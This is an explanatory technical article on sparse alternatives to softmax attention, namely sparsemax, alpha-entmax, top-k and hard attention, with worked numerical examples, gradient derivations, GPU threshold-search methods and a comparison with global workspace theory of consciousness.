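# Sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention as winner-take-all selection

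## What does an attention layer compute, and what is a global workspace?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, use attention to move information from one part of their input to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. For each part of the input, a standard attention layer computes a weighted average over the parts it can access, using weights set by a function called softmax. Softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, but several alternatives do. Sparsemax and entmax replace softmax with another formula, top-k attention keeps a fixed number of the best matches, and hard attention reads a single part or a few.

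Sparsemax, entmax, top-k and hard attention resemble winner-take-all competition, in which one candidate, or a fixed few, stays active and the rest become inactive. Roughly this kind of competition is also central to global workspace theory, one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness. According to the theory, a content becomes conscious when it wins a place in a small shared store, where all the mind's specialised processes can use it. How similar the two are depends on the details of both, starting with how attention is computed.

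### Queries, keys, values and scores

A language model splits text into a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. The vector starts as a learned encoding of the token and its position, and the model's layers then revise it. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each vector had 512 entries.

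Some revisions to a token's vector need information from other positions. In "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the token "it" alone doesn't determine what was too big, so its vector has to take in information from the position of "trophy". Attention layers move this information between positions. The feed-forward network, the other main component of a transformer, processes each position separately.

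To move information between positions, the layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query encodes the kind of information the position needs, the key encodes the kind it contains in a form that can be compared with queries, and the value holds the content the position will pass on. For a given query, the layer then computes a score for every position, which is high when that position's key matches the query well. The score is the dot product of the query and the key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.

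The division affects how sharp the competition between positions can get. If the entries of the query and key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, as in the original model, raw scores would typically lie about 8 away from zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust the network, become extremely small. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings the scores back to a typical size of 1, so the standard design deliberately starts training with fairly mild competition.

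Softmax turns the scores into weights. Writing $z_i$ for the score of position $i$ and $v_i$ for its value, the layer computes

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

It raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, divides each result by their sum to get weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values.

### One query over four positions

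Suppose one query yields the scores 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 at four positions. The exponentials of these scores add to 13.888, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights in the fourth column below. The last two columns repeat the calculation with every score multiplied by 2 and by 10, respectively.

| Position | Score | Exponential | Weight | Weight, scores × 2 | Weight, scores × 10 |
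|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.532 | 0.704 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.323 | 0.259 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.119 | 0.035 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.026 | 0.002 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Position 1 gets the largest weight in every column, and its lead grows with the scale of the scores. The ratio of two softmax weights is $e$ to the power of the gap between their scores, so positions 1 and 2, whose scores differ by 0.5, have weights in a ratio of about 1.65. Doubling the scores squares that ratio, to about 2.72. Position 4 always keeps some weight, because $e$ to any finite power is greater than zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, call this property full support, where the support is the set of positions whose weight is above zero. They treat it as a limitation when the aim is a sparse result.

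Temperature describes the scale of the scores, with a low temperature corresponding to large scores. As the temperature falls towards zero, the softmax weights approach but never reach a winner-take-all result, with all the weight on the top-scoring position (or split evenly among positions that tie for the top). Because the scores come from learned matrices, training can enlarge them, so a softmax layer can come very close to reading one position without any change to the formula. Anyone who claims that exact zeros have a special effect has to explain what they add to weights as lopsided as those in the last column.

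Small weights can still matter, for two reasons. First, the output depends on the size of the values as well as on the weights. If the values at the four positions are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, the output with the original weights is 16.4. Changing the fourth value to 140 raises the output to 19.0, although position 4 still has the same small weight. Second, many small weights can add up. If one position scores 2 and a thousand others score −1, the top position's weight is only about 0.02, and the other thousand share the remaining 98 per cent.

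Softmax layers do exclude some positions completely, but not through competition. When a transformer generates text one token at a time, each position may draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. This mask depends only on word order, so it would exclude a later position that matched the query perfectly, and it never excludes an earlier one for matching badly. A common way to get zeros that depend on the match was to cut off softmax weights below some threshold. The sparsemax function of Martins and Astudillo produces such zeros directly.

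### Heads, layers and the residual stream

One such calculation is an attention head, and a layer contains several that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices and with keys, queries and values of 64 entries. Every position therefore has eight queries in a layer and eight separate sets of weights. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head averages everything it reads into one result, which blurs together kinds of information that several heads can keep apart.

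The encoder of that model, the half that reads the source sentence, had six layers with eight attention heads each. For a sentence of 20 tokens, it therefore computed 20 × 8 × 6 = 960 sets of softmax weights. Each set is a separate competition between positions, and the architecture does not require any two of them to favour the same position.

Each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward network and then the next attention layer. They are connected by the residual stream, which is the term *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses for the vector that the layers update at each position. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original token encoding plus the output of every layer so far. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel because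 it does no processing of its own and all layers pass information to one another through it.

They also showed that the heads of a layer work independently. The original paper concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. This is algebraically equal to a sum in which each head adds its own contribution to the stream, and no head affects another in the same layer. Within a single head, the weights determine only which positions the information comes from. Other matrices determine what the head takes from those positions and how it writes the result at the destination. A position's vector may hold many things at once, such as the word, its grammatical role and material that earlier heads have brought in, so a head that puts all its weight on one position may still extract only a fraction of what is there.

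Information that a layer adds to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information by reading it and writing out its negative. They expect space in the stream to be in very high demand. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already had the chance to write to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. So a transformer has a channel of limited capacity, but in the standard design every layer adds its output to that channel, with no rule for selecting which content enters.

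### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory in a 1988 book. *The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002) traces the theory partly to the cognitive architectures of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. Before the idea was linked to consciousness, Newell's group had found that specialised programs could together solve problems that none could solve alone, provided they could cooperate through a common workspace.

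Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) outline the theory in *A Case for AI Consciousness*. The mind contains many relatively autonomous modules, each devoted to one kind of task. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues counted five main ones in 1998, for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control. The modules work unconsciously and in parallel, and together they can handle a practically unlimited amount of information. They all connect to a single workspace, which can handle only a little at a time. Baars and Franklin (2003) describe this workspace as a fleeting memory capacity whose contents the brain distributes widely to unconscious specialised networks.

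Because the workspace is small, the modules' outputs have to compete for entry. In binocular rivalry, a standard example, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer's experience flips back and forth between the two pictures instead of blending them. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes Baars as saying that "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment". Attention influences which content dominates. In a well-known experiment, people counting the passes of one basketball team often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, explains in the theory's terms that the counting task gives priority to information about the passes, so information about the gorilla may lose the competition and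 stay outside the workspace. In the neuronal version of the theory, the winner enters abruptly, an event neuroscientists call ignition.

The workspace broadcasts the winning content to many modules at once, which is why a person who consciously sees a cup can name it, remember it and reach for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with a pairwise architecture, where modules pass messages directly to one another without pooling information. Some philosophers distinguish two senses of consciousness: felt experience, and access, which means that information is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) treat global workspace theory as an account of access. On that reading, one can compare the theory with a neural network without first deciding whether the network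 feels anything.

### Why softmax invites the comparison

The name softmax comes from John Bridle, a speech-recognition researcher who used the normalised exponential to make a classifier's outputs positive and sum to one. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, he called it a differentiable generalisation of the winner-take-all operation of picking the largest value, and for that reason liked to refer to it as "soft max". Differentiability helps in training because a small change in a score produces a small change in the output, which gives training a slope to follow. Strict winner-take-all selection provides no such slope, because its output stays the same until the winner changes.

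The positions compete in the sense that the weights have a fixed total, so one position can gain only if others lose. Raising the third score in the example from 0.5 to 2 lowers the weight of position 1 from 0.532 to 0.376, although its own score is unchanged. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (2020) compares this mechanism with the attention that selects what enters the workspace. In a transformer, the match between query and key determines what information passes to the next stage. A person's current task would then correspond to the query, and a loud noise that breaks through regardless of the task would have a "master key" that fits every query.

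The analogy fits less well for information that loses the competition. According to the theory, information about the gorilla stays out of the workspace, but position 4 still supplies 2.6 per cent of the average. Juliani and colleagues define attention as the selection of some of the available information and the "necessary exclusion" of the rest, and softmax, taken literally, excludes nothing. A weight of exactly zero seems to solve this problem, because position 4's value could then change from 40 to 140 or 14 million without changing that head's output for that query.

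But the repair applies to only one head and one query at a time. In global workspace theory, a single competition has a result that holds for every module. The encoder above runs 960 separate competitions for a 20-token sentence, and making each one strict does not by itself make them agree. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, discusses the concern that transformers lack any attentional competition over a limited-capacity bottleneck. Replacing softmax with a function that returns zeros might resolve that concern by giving a model the exclusive selection that the theory describes, or it might only sharpen a choice that the model still makes separately for each query.

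## How do sparsemax and entmax give losing positions a weight of exactly zero?

Unlike softmax, sparsemax and entmax compute a threshold for each query from all its scores, subtract it from each score, and set any negative result to zero.

### Sparsemax as the nearest valid set of weights

Attention weights are a list of nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex, $\Delta$. For two positions it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle. Every list on the simplex's boundary contains at least one zero.

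Martins and Astudillo defined sparsemax as the point of the simplex closest to the scores in ordinary Euclidean distance:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \lVert p - z \rVert^2 .$$

If two positions have scores (2, 1.5), the nearest point on the segment is (0.75, 0.25), so both get some weight. If the scores are (2, 0.5), the nearest point on the infinite line through the segment is (1.25, −0.25), which isn't valid because one weight is negative. The nearest valid point is the end of the segment, (1, 0), so the second position gets exactly zero. Whenever the nearest point with weights summing to 1 falls outside the simplex, the projection is on the simplex's boundary, where at least one weight is zero.

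The general formula follows from standard constrained optimisation. Minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - z \rVert^2$ with a multiplier $\tau$ for the requirement that the weights add up to one, and a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$ for the requirement that $p_i$ is not negative. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $p_i = z_i - \tau + \mu_i$, and at the optimum $\mu_i$ can be positive only where $p_i = 0$. So a position with positive weight has $p_i = z_i - \tau$. A position with zero weight has $\mu_i = \tau - z_i$, and since this can't be negative, its score must be at or below $\tau$. Together these give

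$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\tau$ is the one value at which the weights add up to one.

### Finding the threshold

The formula leaves only $\tau$ to find. Since sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score, it keeps the positions in order, and *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) uses this to show that the support always consists of the $k$ highest-scoring positions for some $k$. If we knew $k$, the threshold would be

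$$\tau = \frac{(\text{sum of the top } k \text{ scores}) - 1}{k}.$$

The algorithm sorts the scores and takes the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th score is above the threshold computed from the top $k$ scores. For the earlier scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, it runs as follows.

- With $k = 1$, the threshold would be 2 − 1 = 1, and the first score, 2, is above it.
- With $k = 2$, the threshold would be (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25, and the second score, 1.5, is above it.
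- With $k = 3$, the threshold would be (4 − 1)/3 = 1, and the third score, 0.5, is below it.
- With $k = 4$, the threshold would be (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the fourth score, −1, is below it.

So $k = 2$ and $\tau = 1.25$, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Sorting $K$ scores takes time proportional to $K \log K$, but faster methods take time proportional to $K$.

Position 3's score could rise from 0.5 to 1.25 without changing any of the four weights. Above 1.25, position 3 joins the support and its weight grows gradually from zero. At a score of 1.4, for instance, the weights become 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

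Against a thousand positions scoring −1, the position scoring 2 keeps only about 2 per cent of the weight under softmax but all of it under sparsemax. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved a general version that also covers entmax. For any set of scores, there is a level below which an added score leaves the existing weights unchanged, whereas under softmax any added score reduces them.

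Sparsemax and entmax do not limit the number of winners. If a thousand positions tie for the top score, sparsemax gives each of them a weight of 0.001, so every position in an input can get a nonzero weight.

### The same objective with a different regulariser

Softmax and sparsemax look unrelated as formulas, but both solve the same kind of maximisation problem. Suppose we choose weights to make the expected score $\sum_i p_i z_i$ as large as possible. The answer is to put all the weight on the top-scoring position. This plain maximum gives training no slope to follow. The remedy, as Niculae, Martins and colleagues (2018), in *SparseMAP*, describe it, is to add a regulariser $H(p)$, a term that gets larger as the weights spread out:

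$$\max_{p \in \Delta}\ \sum_i p_i z_i + H(p).$$

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) shows that the two functions differ only in the choice of $H$. Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, gives softmax, and Gini entropy, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)$, gives sparsemax. The sparsemax result follows from expanding $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - z\rVert^2$, which equals $\sum_i p_i z_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$ plus a constant. Because the weights add up to one, Gini entropy is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$ plus a constant, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the expected score plus Gini entropy.

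In the example, putting all the weight on position 1 gives an expected score of 2 and a Gini entropy of 0. The sparsemax weights lower the expected score to 1.875 but raise the entropy to 0.1875, so the total rises from 2 to 2.0625.

Sparsemax can produce zeros and softmax cannot because their regularisers have different slopes at zero. Softmax uses Shannon entropy, whose slope at zero is infinite, so moving a tiny amount of weight to a position that has none always increases the total of expected score and entropy, however low the position's score. Sparsemax uses Gini entropy, whose slope at zero is only one half, so a low enough score can outweigh it. For position 3, the score of 0.5 plus the slope of 0.5 comes to 1. The same sum is 1.75 for positions 1 and 2 at their sparsemax weights, so moving weight from either of them to position 3 would lower the total.

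### Alpha-entmax

Peters and colleagues then asked whether anything lies between the two. They took a family of entropies that the physicist Constantino Tsallis had proposed in 1988, indexed by a number $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)} \sum_i \left(p_i - p_i^{\alpha}\right).$$

At $\alpha = 2$ this is Gini entropy, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches Shannon entropy. Using it as the regulariser gives alpha-entmax, whose solution has the form

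$$p_i = \max\big((\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)},$$

again with $\tau$ set so that the weights add up to one. The cut-off on the original scale of the scores is $\tau/(\alpha-1)$. The slope of $H_\alpha$ at zero weight is $1/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$, which is finite for every $\alpha$ above 1, so the whole family can return exact zeros. The slope is 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$, about 1.33 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and about 99 at $\alpha = 1.01$. As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, a position needs an ever lower score to end up with exactly nothing.

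The value $\alpha = 1.5$ has become a common choice, partly because Peters and colleagues found an exact algorithm for it. The weights are then squares, $(z_i/2 - \tau)^2$, and once the support is known the threshold is the solution of a quadratic equation (for sparsemax the equation is linear). Halving the example's scores gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5. If two positions share the weight, the threshold comes out at 0.179, but the third halved score is above that, so the third position has to be in the support. With three positions the equation is

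$$(1-\tau)^2 + (0.75-\tau)^2 + (0.25-\tau)^2 = 1,$$

which gives $\tau = 0.181$ and weights of 0.671, 0.324, 0.005 and 0. Position 3 stays in by a hair, and position 4 is out.

| Position | Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax | 1.5-entmax, scores × 2 | Sparsemax, scores × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.75 | 0.831 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.25 | 0.169 | 0 |
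| 3 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### When one position takes all the weight

The last column of the table shows strict winner-take-all selection, and the formula gives the exact condition for it. For position 1 to have a weight of 1, we need $(\alpha - 1)z_1 - \tau = 1$, so $\tau = (\alpha - 1)z_1 - 1$. For the runner-up to have a weight of 0, we need $(\alpha - 1) z_2 \le \tau$. Combining the two gives

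$$z_1 - z_2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}.$$

This margin is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax. It shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, so at very high $\alpha$ a tiny lead is enough for one position to get all the weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the margin grows without limit. This is consistent with softmax, the $\alpha = 1$ case, which never gives one position all the weight.

In the example the top two scores differ by 0.5, so sparsemax splits the weight between them. Doubling the scores to 4, 3, 1 and −2 widens the gap to 1, which is enough for sparsemax to put all the weight on position 1. Under 1.5-entmax, position 2 still gets 0.169 after doubling, and the scores must be four times their original size before position 1 gets all the weight. Martins and Astudillo note that sparsemax reaches the same winner-take-all limit as softmax, but at a nonzero temperature.

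Under $\alpha$-entmax, any position that scores at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ below the highest score gets zero weight, whatever the other scores are. Sparsemax is the case $\alpha = 2$, so only positions that score less than 1 below the highest score can receive any weight.

The number of exact zeros therefore depends heavily on the scale of the scores, which training can raise or lower without changing $\alpha$. Choosing sparsemax over softmax makes exact zeros possible but doesn't fix how many appear.

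### What the zeros do to learning

Training adjusts a network by working out how a small change in each number would affect the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For attention, this requires the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each weight for a small change in each score. For softmax the entry for weight $i$ and score $j$ is $p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Martins and Astudillo derived the entry for sparsemax:

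$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \delta_{ij} - \dfrac{1}{|S|} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are both in the support } S, \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of positions in the support. With two positions in the support, raising the first score by 0.1 moves 0.05 of weight from position 2 to position 1. The derivative exists everywhere except at the points where a position enters or leaves the support.

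Peters and colleagues derived the Jacobian of entmax for any $\alpha$. Let $s_i = p_i^{2-\alpha}$ for positions in the support and 0 for the rest. Then each entry is $s_i\delta_{ij} - s_i s_j / \sum_k s_k$, which reduces to the softmax formula at $\alpha = 1$ and the sparsemax formula at $\alpha = 2$. Sparsemax's derivatives depend only on which positions are in the support, so they are identical for the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). For other values of $\alpha$ the derivatives also depend on the weights, which Peters and colleagues suggest may make them more informative. When a position enters the support, its $s_i$ grows from zero under 1.5-entmax but jumps straight to 1 under sparsemax, so the derivatives change more smoothly under 1.5-entmax.

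The zeros in the Jacobian cause the main difficulty for training. Suppose position 3 holds the information the query needs, so that each extra unit of weight on it would lower the loss by 1, and the other positions make no difference. The gradient on its score is then −0.105 under softmax and −0.066 under 1.5-entmax, so a training step would raise the score. Under sparsemax, the layer's output doesn't depend on position 3, so the gradient is exactly 0 and training gets no signal, through this query's weights, that position 3 would have been useful. The value vector at position 3 gets no gradient from this query either, because its weight is zero.

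A small training step on the scores alone can't bring position 3 back by lowering the winners' scores. For sparsemax, the gradients on the scores in the support always add up to zero, so such a step leaves their total, and therefore $\tau$, unchanged. But position 3's score can still rise above the threshold, because the same query and key matrices compute the scores for every position, query and training example, and other layers keep changing the vectors that go into them. Once its score is above the threshold, position 3 gets a gradient of its own.

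When the support contains a single position, the only entry of the Jacobian that could be non-zero is 1 − 1/1 = 0, so none of the scores gets any gradient. Sparsemax then behaves locally like a plain maximum, and only the value of the winning position gets a gradient from that query. Softmax has a milder form of the same problem when one weight is close to 1.

Sparse functions don't have this difficulty in a classifier's output layer, where a label identifies the correct answer. Martins and Astudillo couldn't use the usual loss there, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, because it is infinite when that probability is zero. They designed a loss whose gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If position 3 were the correct answer in the example, the gradient would be (0.75, 0.25, −1, 0), a strong push towards an answer that currently has zero probability.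 This loss can't be applied inside an attention layer because no label identifies the position the query should have read.

Exact zeros can also strengthen the gradients that reach positions inside the support. Vasylenko and colleagues count the paths a gradient can take back through a transformer with $n$ positions and $L$ layers. There are on the order of $n^L$ paths under softmax, but only $s^L$ if each query's support has at most $s$ positions. For 1,000 positions and 8 layers, a support of 10 cuts the count from $10^{24}$ to $10^8$. Concentrating the signal on fewer paths should keep it from fading, and in an 8-layer network trained to copy information over long distances, they measured substantially larger gradients with entmax than with softmax. Positions outside a query's support still get no gradient from that query.

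Starting with dense attention is one way to reduce the risk of shutting out useful positions too early. In *AdaSplash*, Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025) continued training the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT on two billion tokens. To make the change from dense to sparse attention smooth, they raised $\alpha$ linearly from 1 to its target of 1.5 or 2 during the first billion tokens, then held it fixed.

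### Learning alpha for each head

Training can also set $\alpha$. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) gave every attention head its own $\alpha$, reasoning that some heads single out individual words and others spread their attention over phrases. They wrote $\alpha = 1 + \text{sigmoid}(a)$ and trained $a$ with the network's other parameters. The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ always lies between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). The base transformer has 48 heads for each of three kinds of attention (within the source sentence, within the translation, and from the translation to the source), so this adds only 144 parameters.

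The hard part was the derivative of the weights with respect to $\alpha$, because entmax is defined as the solution of an optimisation problem. Correia and colleagues found a closed formula. For $\alpha > 1$, it can be written as

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \alpha} = r_i - \tilde p_i \sum_j r_j , \qquad r_i = \frac{p_i}{(\alpha-1)^2} - \frac{p_i \log p_i}{\alpha-1}, \quad \tilde p_i = \frac{p_i^{2-\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{2-\alpha}},$$

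with the sums running over the support. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the example gives rates of 0.232, −0.050, −0.182 and 0 for the four positions. A slightly higher $\alpha$ therefore takes weight mostly from position 3, which is already close to the edge, and gives it to position 1. If that shift lowers the loss, training raises $\alpha$ for that head.

Like the Jacobian, this derivative is zero for positions outside the support, and for every position when there is a single winner, so a query that reads one position contributes nothing to the learning of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ falls for other reasons, positions can still re-enter the support, because the cut-off falls with it (from 1.25 under sparsemax to 0.36 under 1.5-entmax in the example). In the translation models of Correia and colleagues, $\alpha$ mostly fell at the start of training, and after about a thousand steps some heads reversed and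 became sparser. They suggest that dense attention may be preferable while the network is still uncertain, which fits the argument for starting dense.

### Setting sparsity through the scale of the scores

Because the margin depends on scale, a designer can leave $\alpha$ alone and control sparsity by rescaling the scores. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, did this with sparsegen, which adds a term to the sparsemax objective:

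$$\text{sparsegen}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta}\ \lVert p - g(z)\rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda < 1 .$$

Here $g$ transforms each score separately, and in the simplest version it leaves the scores unchanged. The extra term favours concentrated weights when $\lambda$ is positive and spread-out weights when it is negative. Collecting the terms in $p$ shows that sparsegen is sparsemax applied to $g(z)/(1-\lambda)$. In the running example, $\lambda = 0.5$ doubles the scores and leaves one winner, while $\lambda = 0$ is ordinary sparsemax and leaves two. At $\lambda = -3$ the weights are 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, and at $\lambda = -9$ all four positions get some weight. The gradient is also multiplied by $1/(1-\lambda)$, so stronger sparsity comes with larger derivatives inside the support.

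The result also depends on $g$. If $g$ is the exponential function and $\lambda$ equals one minus the sum of the exponentials, the input to sparsemax is already a valid set of weights, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the result is softmax.

Laha and colleagues also object that sparsemax gives the same weights, (0, 1), for the scores (0, 1) and (100, 101), because it depends only on the differences between scores. They argue that the weights for (100, 101) should be closer to an even split, since those scores are almost equal in relative terms. Softmax also depends only on differences. Their alternative, sparsehourglass, has a parameter that trades off sensitivity to differences against sensitivity to ratios.

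Vasylenko and colleagues give a reason to vary the scale with the length of the input. If scores behave like independent draws from a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest grows roughly with the square root of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of positions. Going from a thousand positions to a million widens it by about 40 per cent. With a fixed margin, longer inputs would tend to produce sparser attention, whether or not more positions are relevant. Their method, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$ before applying entmax with a fixed $\alpha$. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each query from its own learned vectors. With $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the factor cancels the growth in the gap.

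### Computing the threshold on a GPU

All these variants need a threshold for every query in every head. For an input of 100,000 tokens, a single head has ten billion scores, which are impractical to store. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of softmax attention, avoids storing them all by loading blocks of queries and keys into the small, fast memory on the graphics processor (GPU), computing the scores there, and discarding them after adding them to a running total. This works because the softmax denominator is a plain sum. The entmax threshold is not a plain sum, because which scores count towards it depends on the threshold itself. Sorting the scores would show which ones count, but sorting is slow on GPUs and needs all the scores at once.

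For any trial value of $\tau$, one pass over the keys is enough to sum the resulting weights and tell whether the value is too high or too low. The simplest search is bisection, which starts from an interval that must contain $\tau$ and halves it with each pass. For 1.5-entmax on the example, the interval is 0 to 0.5, and the successive midpoints 0.25, 0.125 and 0.1875 approach the true value of 0.1808.

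In each pass, AdaSplash, the method of Gonçalves and colleagues, computes the total and its first and second derivatives with respect to $\tau$, which are also plain sums. It then combines the three using Halley's method to estimate the threshold. Starting from 0.25, the first step gives 0.1792 and the second gives 0.18075, which matches the exact threshold to five decimal places. Halley's method can overshoot when the starting point is poor, so AdaSplash keeps the bisection interval and takes a bisection step whenever a Halley step falls outside it. At $\alpha = 1.5$, AdaSplash reached the limit of numerical precision in 3 iterations, compared with 23 for bisection.

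Once AdaSplash has the thresholds, it records which blocks of the weight grid contain at least one non-zero weight and skips the others when computing the output and the gradients. The zeros in the Jacobian, which keep some positions from learning, also directly reduce the computation.

The search for the threshold still needs repeated passes over the keys. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by starting from a better estimate of the threshold. It shifts the scaled scores so that the highest is 1, which guarantees that the threshold lies between 0 and 1 and that every score below 0 gets zero weight. It then groups the remaining scores into a histogram with 8 bins by default, small enough to stay in fast memory. Treating every score as if it sat at the lower edge of its bin gives a small problem that can be solved exactly, and the solution is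 the starting estimate. In the example, the scaled scores 1, 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.875, 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimated threshold is 0.115.

The estimate is never above the true threshold and never more than one bin width below it, so the support it implies always contains the true support. One corrective pass is then usually enough. AdaSplash-2 also chooses its corrective formula based on $\alpha$, because the second derivative in Halley's method can become unbounded when $\alpha$ is above 1.5.

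A language model generates text one token at a time and keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache. Reading this cache takes up much of the generation time, and ordinary entmax has to read all of it to find which tokens get zero weight. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) estimates the threshold before reading. It splits the cache into pages and stores the average and spread of the keys in each page. For a new query, it uses these summaries to approximate the scores within each page as a bell curve, then estimates the threshold by solving for the $\tau$ at which the expected weights add up to one. The model then reads only the pages likely to contain a score above $\tau$.

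If the pages the method reads contain the whole support, the output is exactly what reading the entire cache would have given. Softmax has no equivalent guarantee. Leaving out positions 3 and 4 of the example discards 14.5 per cent of the softmax weight, 0.5 per cent of the 1.5-entmax weight and none of the sparsemax weight. Duarte and colleagues prove that the worst possible error in the output is proportional to the discarded weight. Their method can miss a page that belongs to the support, because the bell curve is only an approximation. Adding a safety margin to the estimated threshold makes this less likely but requires reading more pages.

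## How do top-k and hard attention choose winners, and how are they trained?

Sparsemax and entmax compute a cut-off from the scores, so the number of winners differs from query to query. Top-k attention fixes the number in advance, and hard attention usually fixes it at one. Top-k and hard attention are harder to train than softmax because the set of winners changes abruptly as the scores change.

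### Keeping the k highest scores

In *Explicit Sparse Transformer*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2019) modify standard attention by finding the k-th largest score for each query and setting every lower score to minus infinity before applying softmax. They chose k = 8 after trying 4, 8, 16 and 32 on two translation datasets.

For the scores 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 with k = 2, the layer discards the last two. The exponentials of the remaining scores, 7.389 and 4.482, add up to 11.871, so the weights are 0.622, 0.378, 0 and 0. The table compares this with sparsemax on several sets of scores.

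| Scores | Top-2 weights | Sparsemax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.622, 0.378, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| 4, 3, 1, −2 | 0.731, 0.269, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 0.525, 0.475, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 2, −3, −4, −5 | 0.993, 0.007, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Top-2 attention keeps the two highest-scoring positions in every row. It drops a position that scores 1.8 if two others score higher, even when the best score is only 2, and it keeps one that scores −3 if only one other scores higher. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number never changes which positions it keeps, whereas doubling the scores under sparsemax removes position 2. Only ties can change the number of winners, because the layer of Zhao and colleagues keeps every score equal to the k-th largest.

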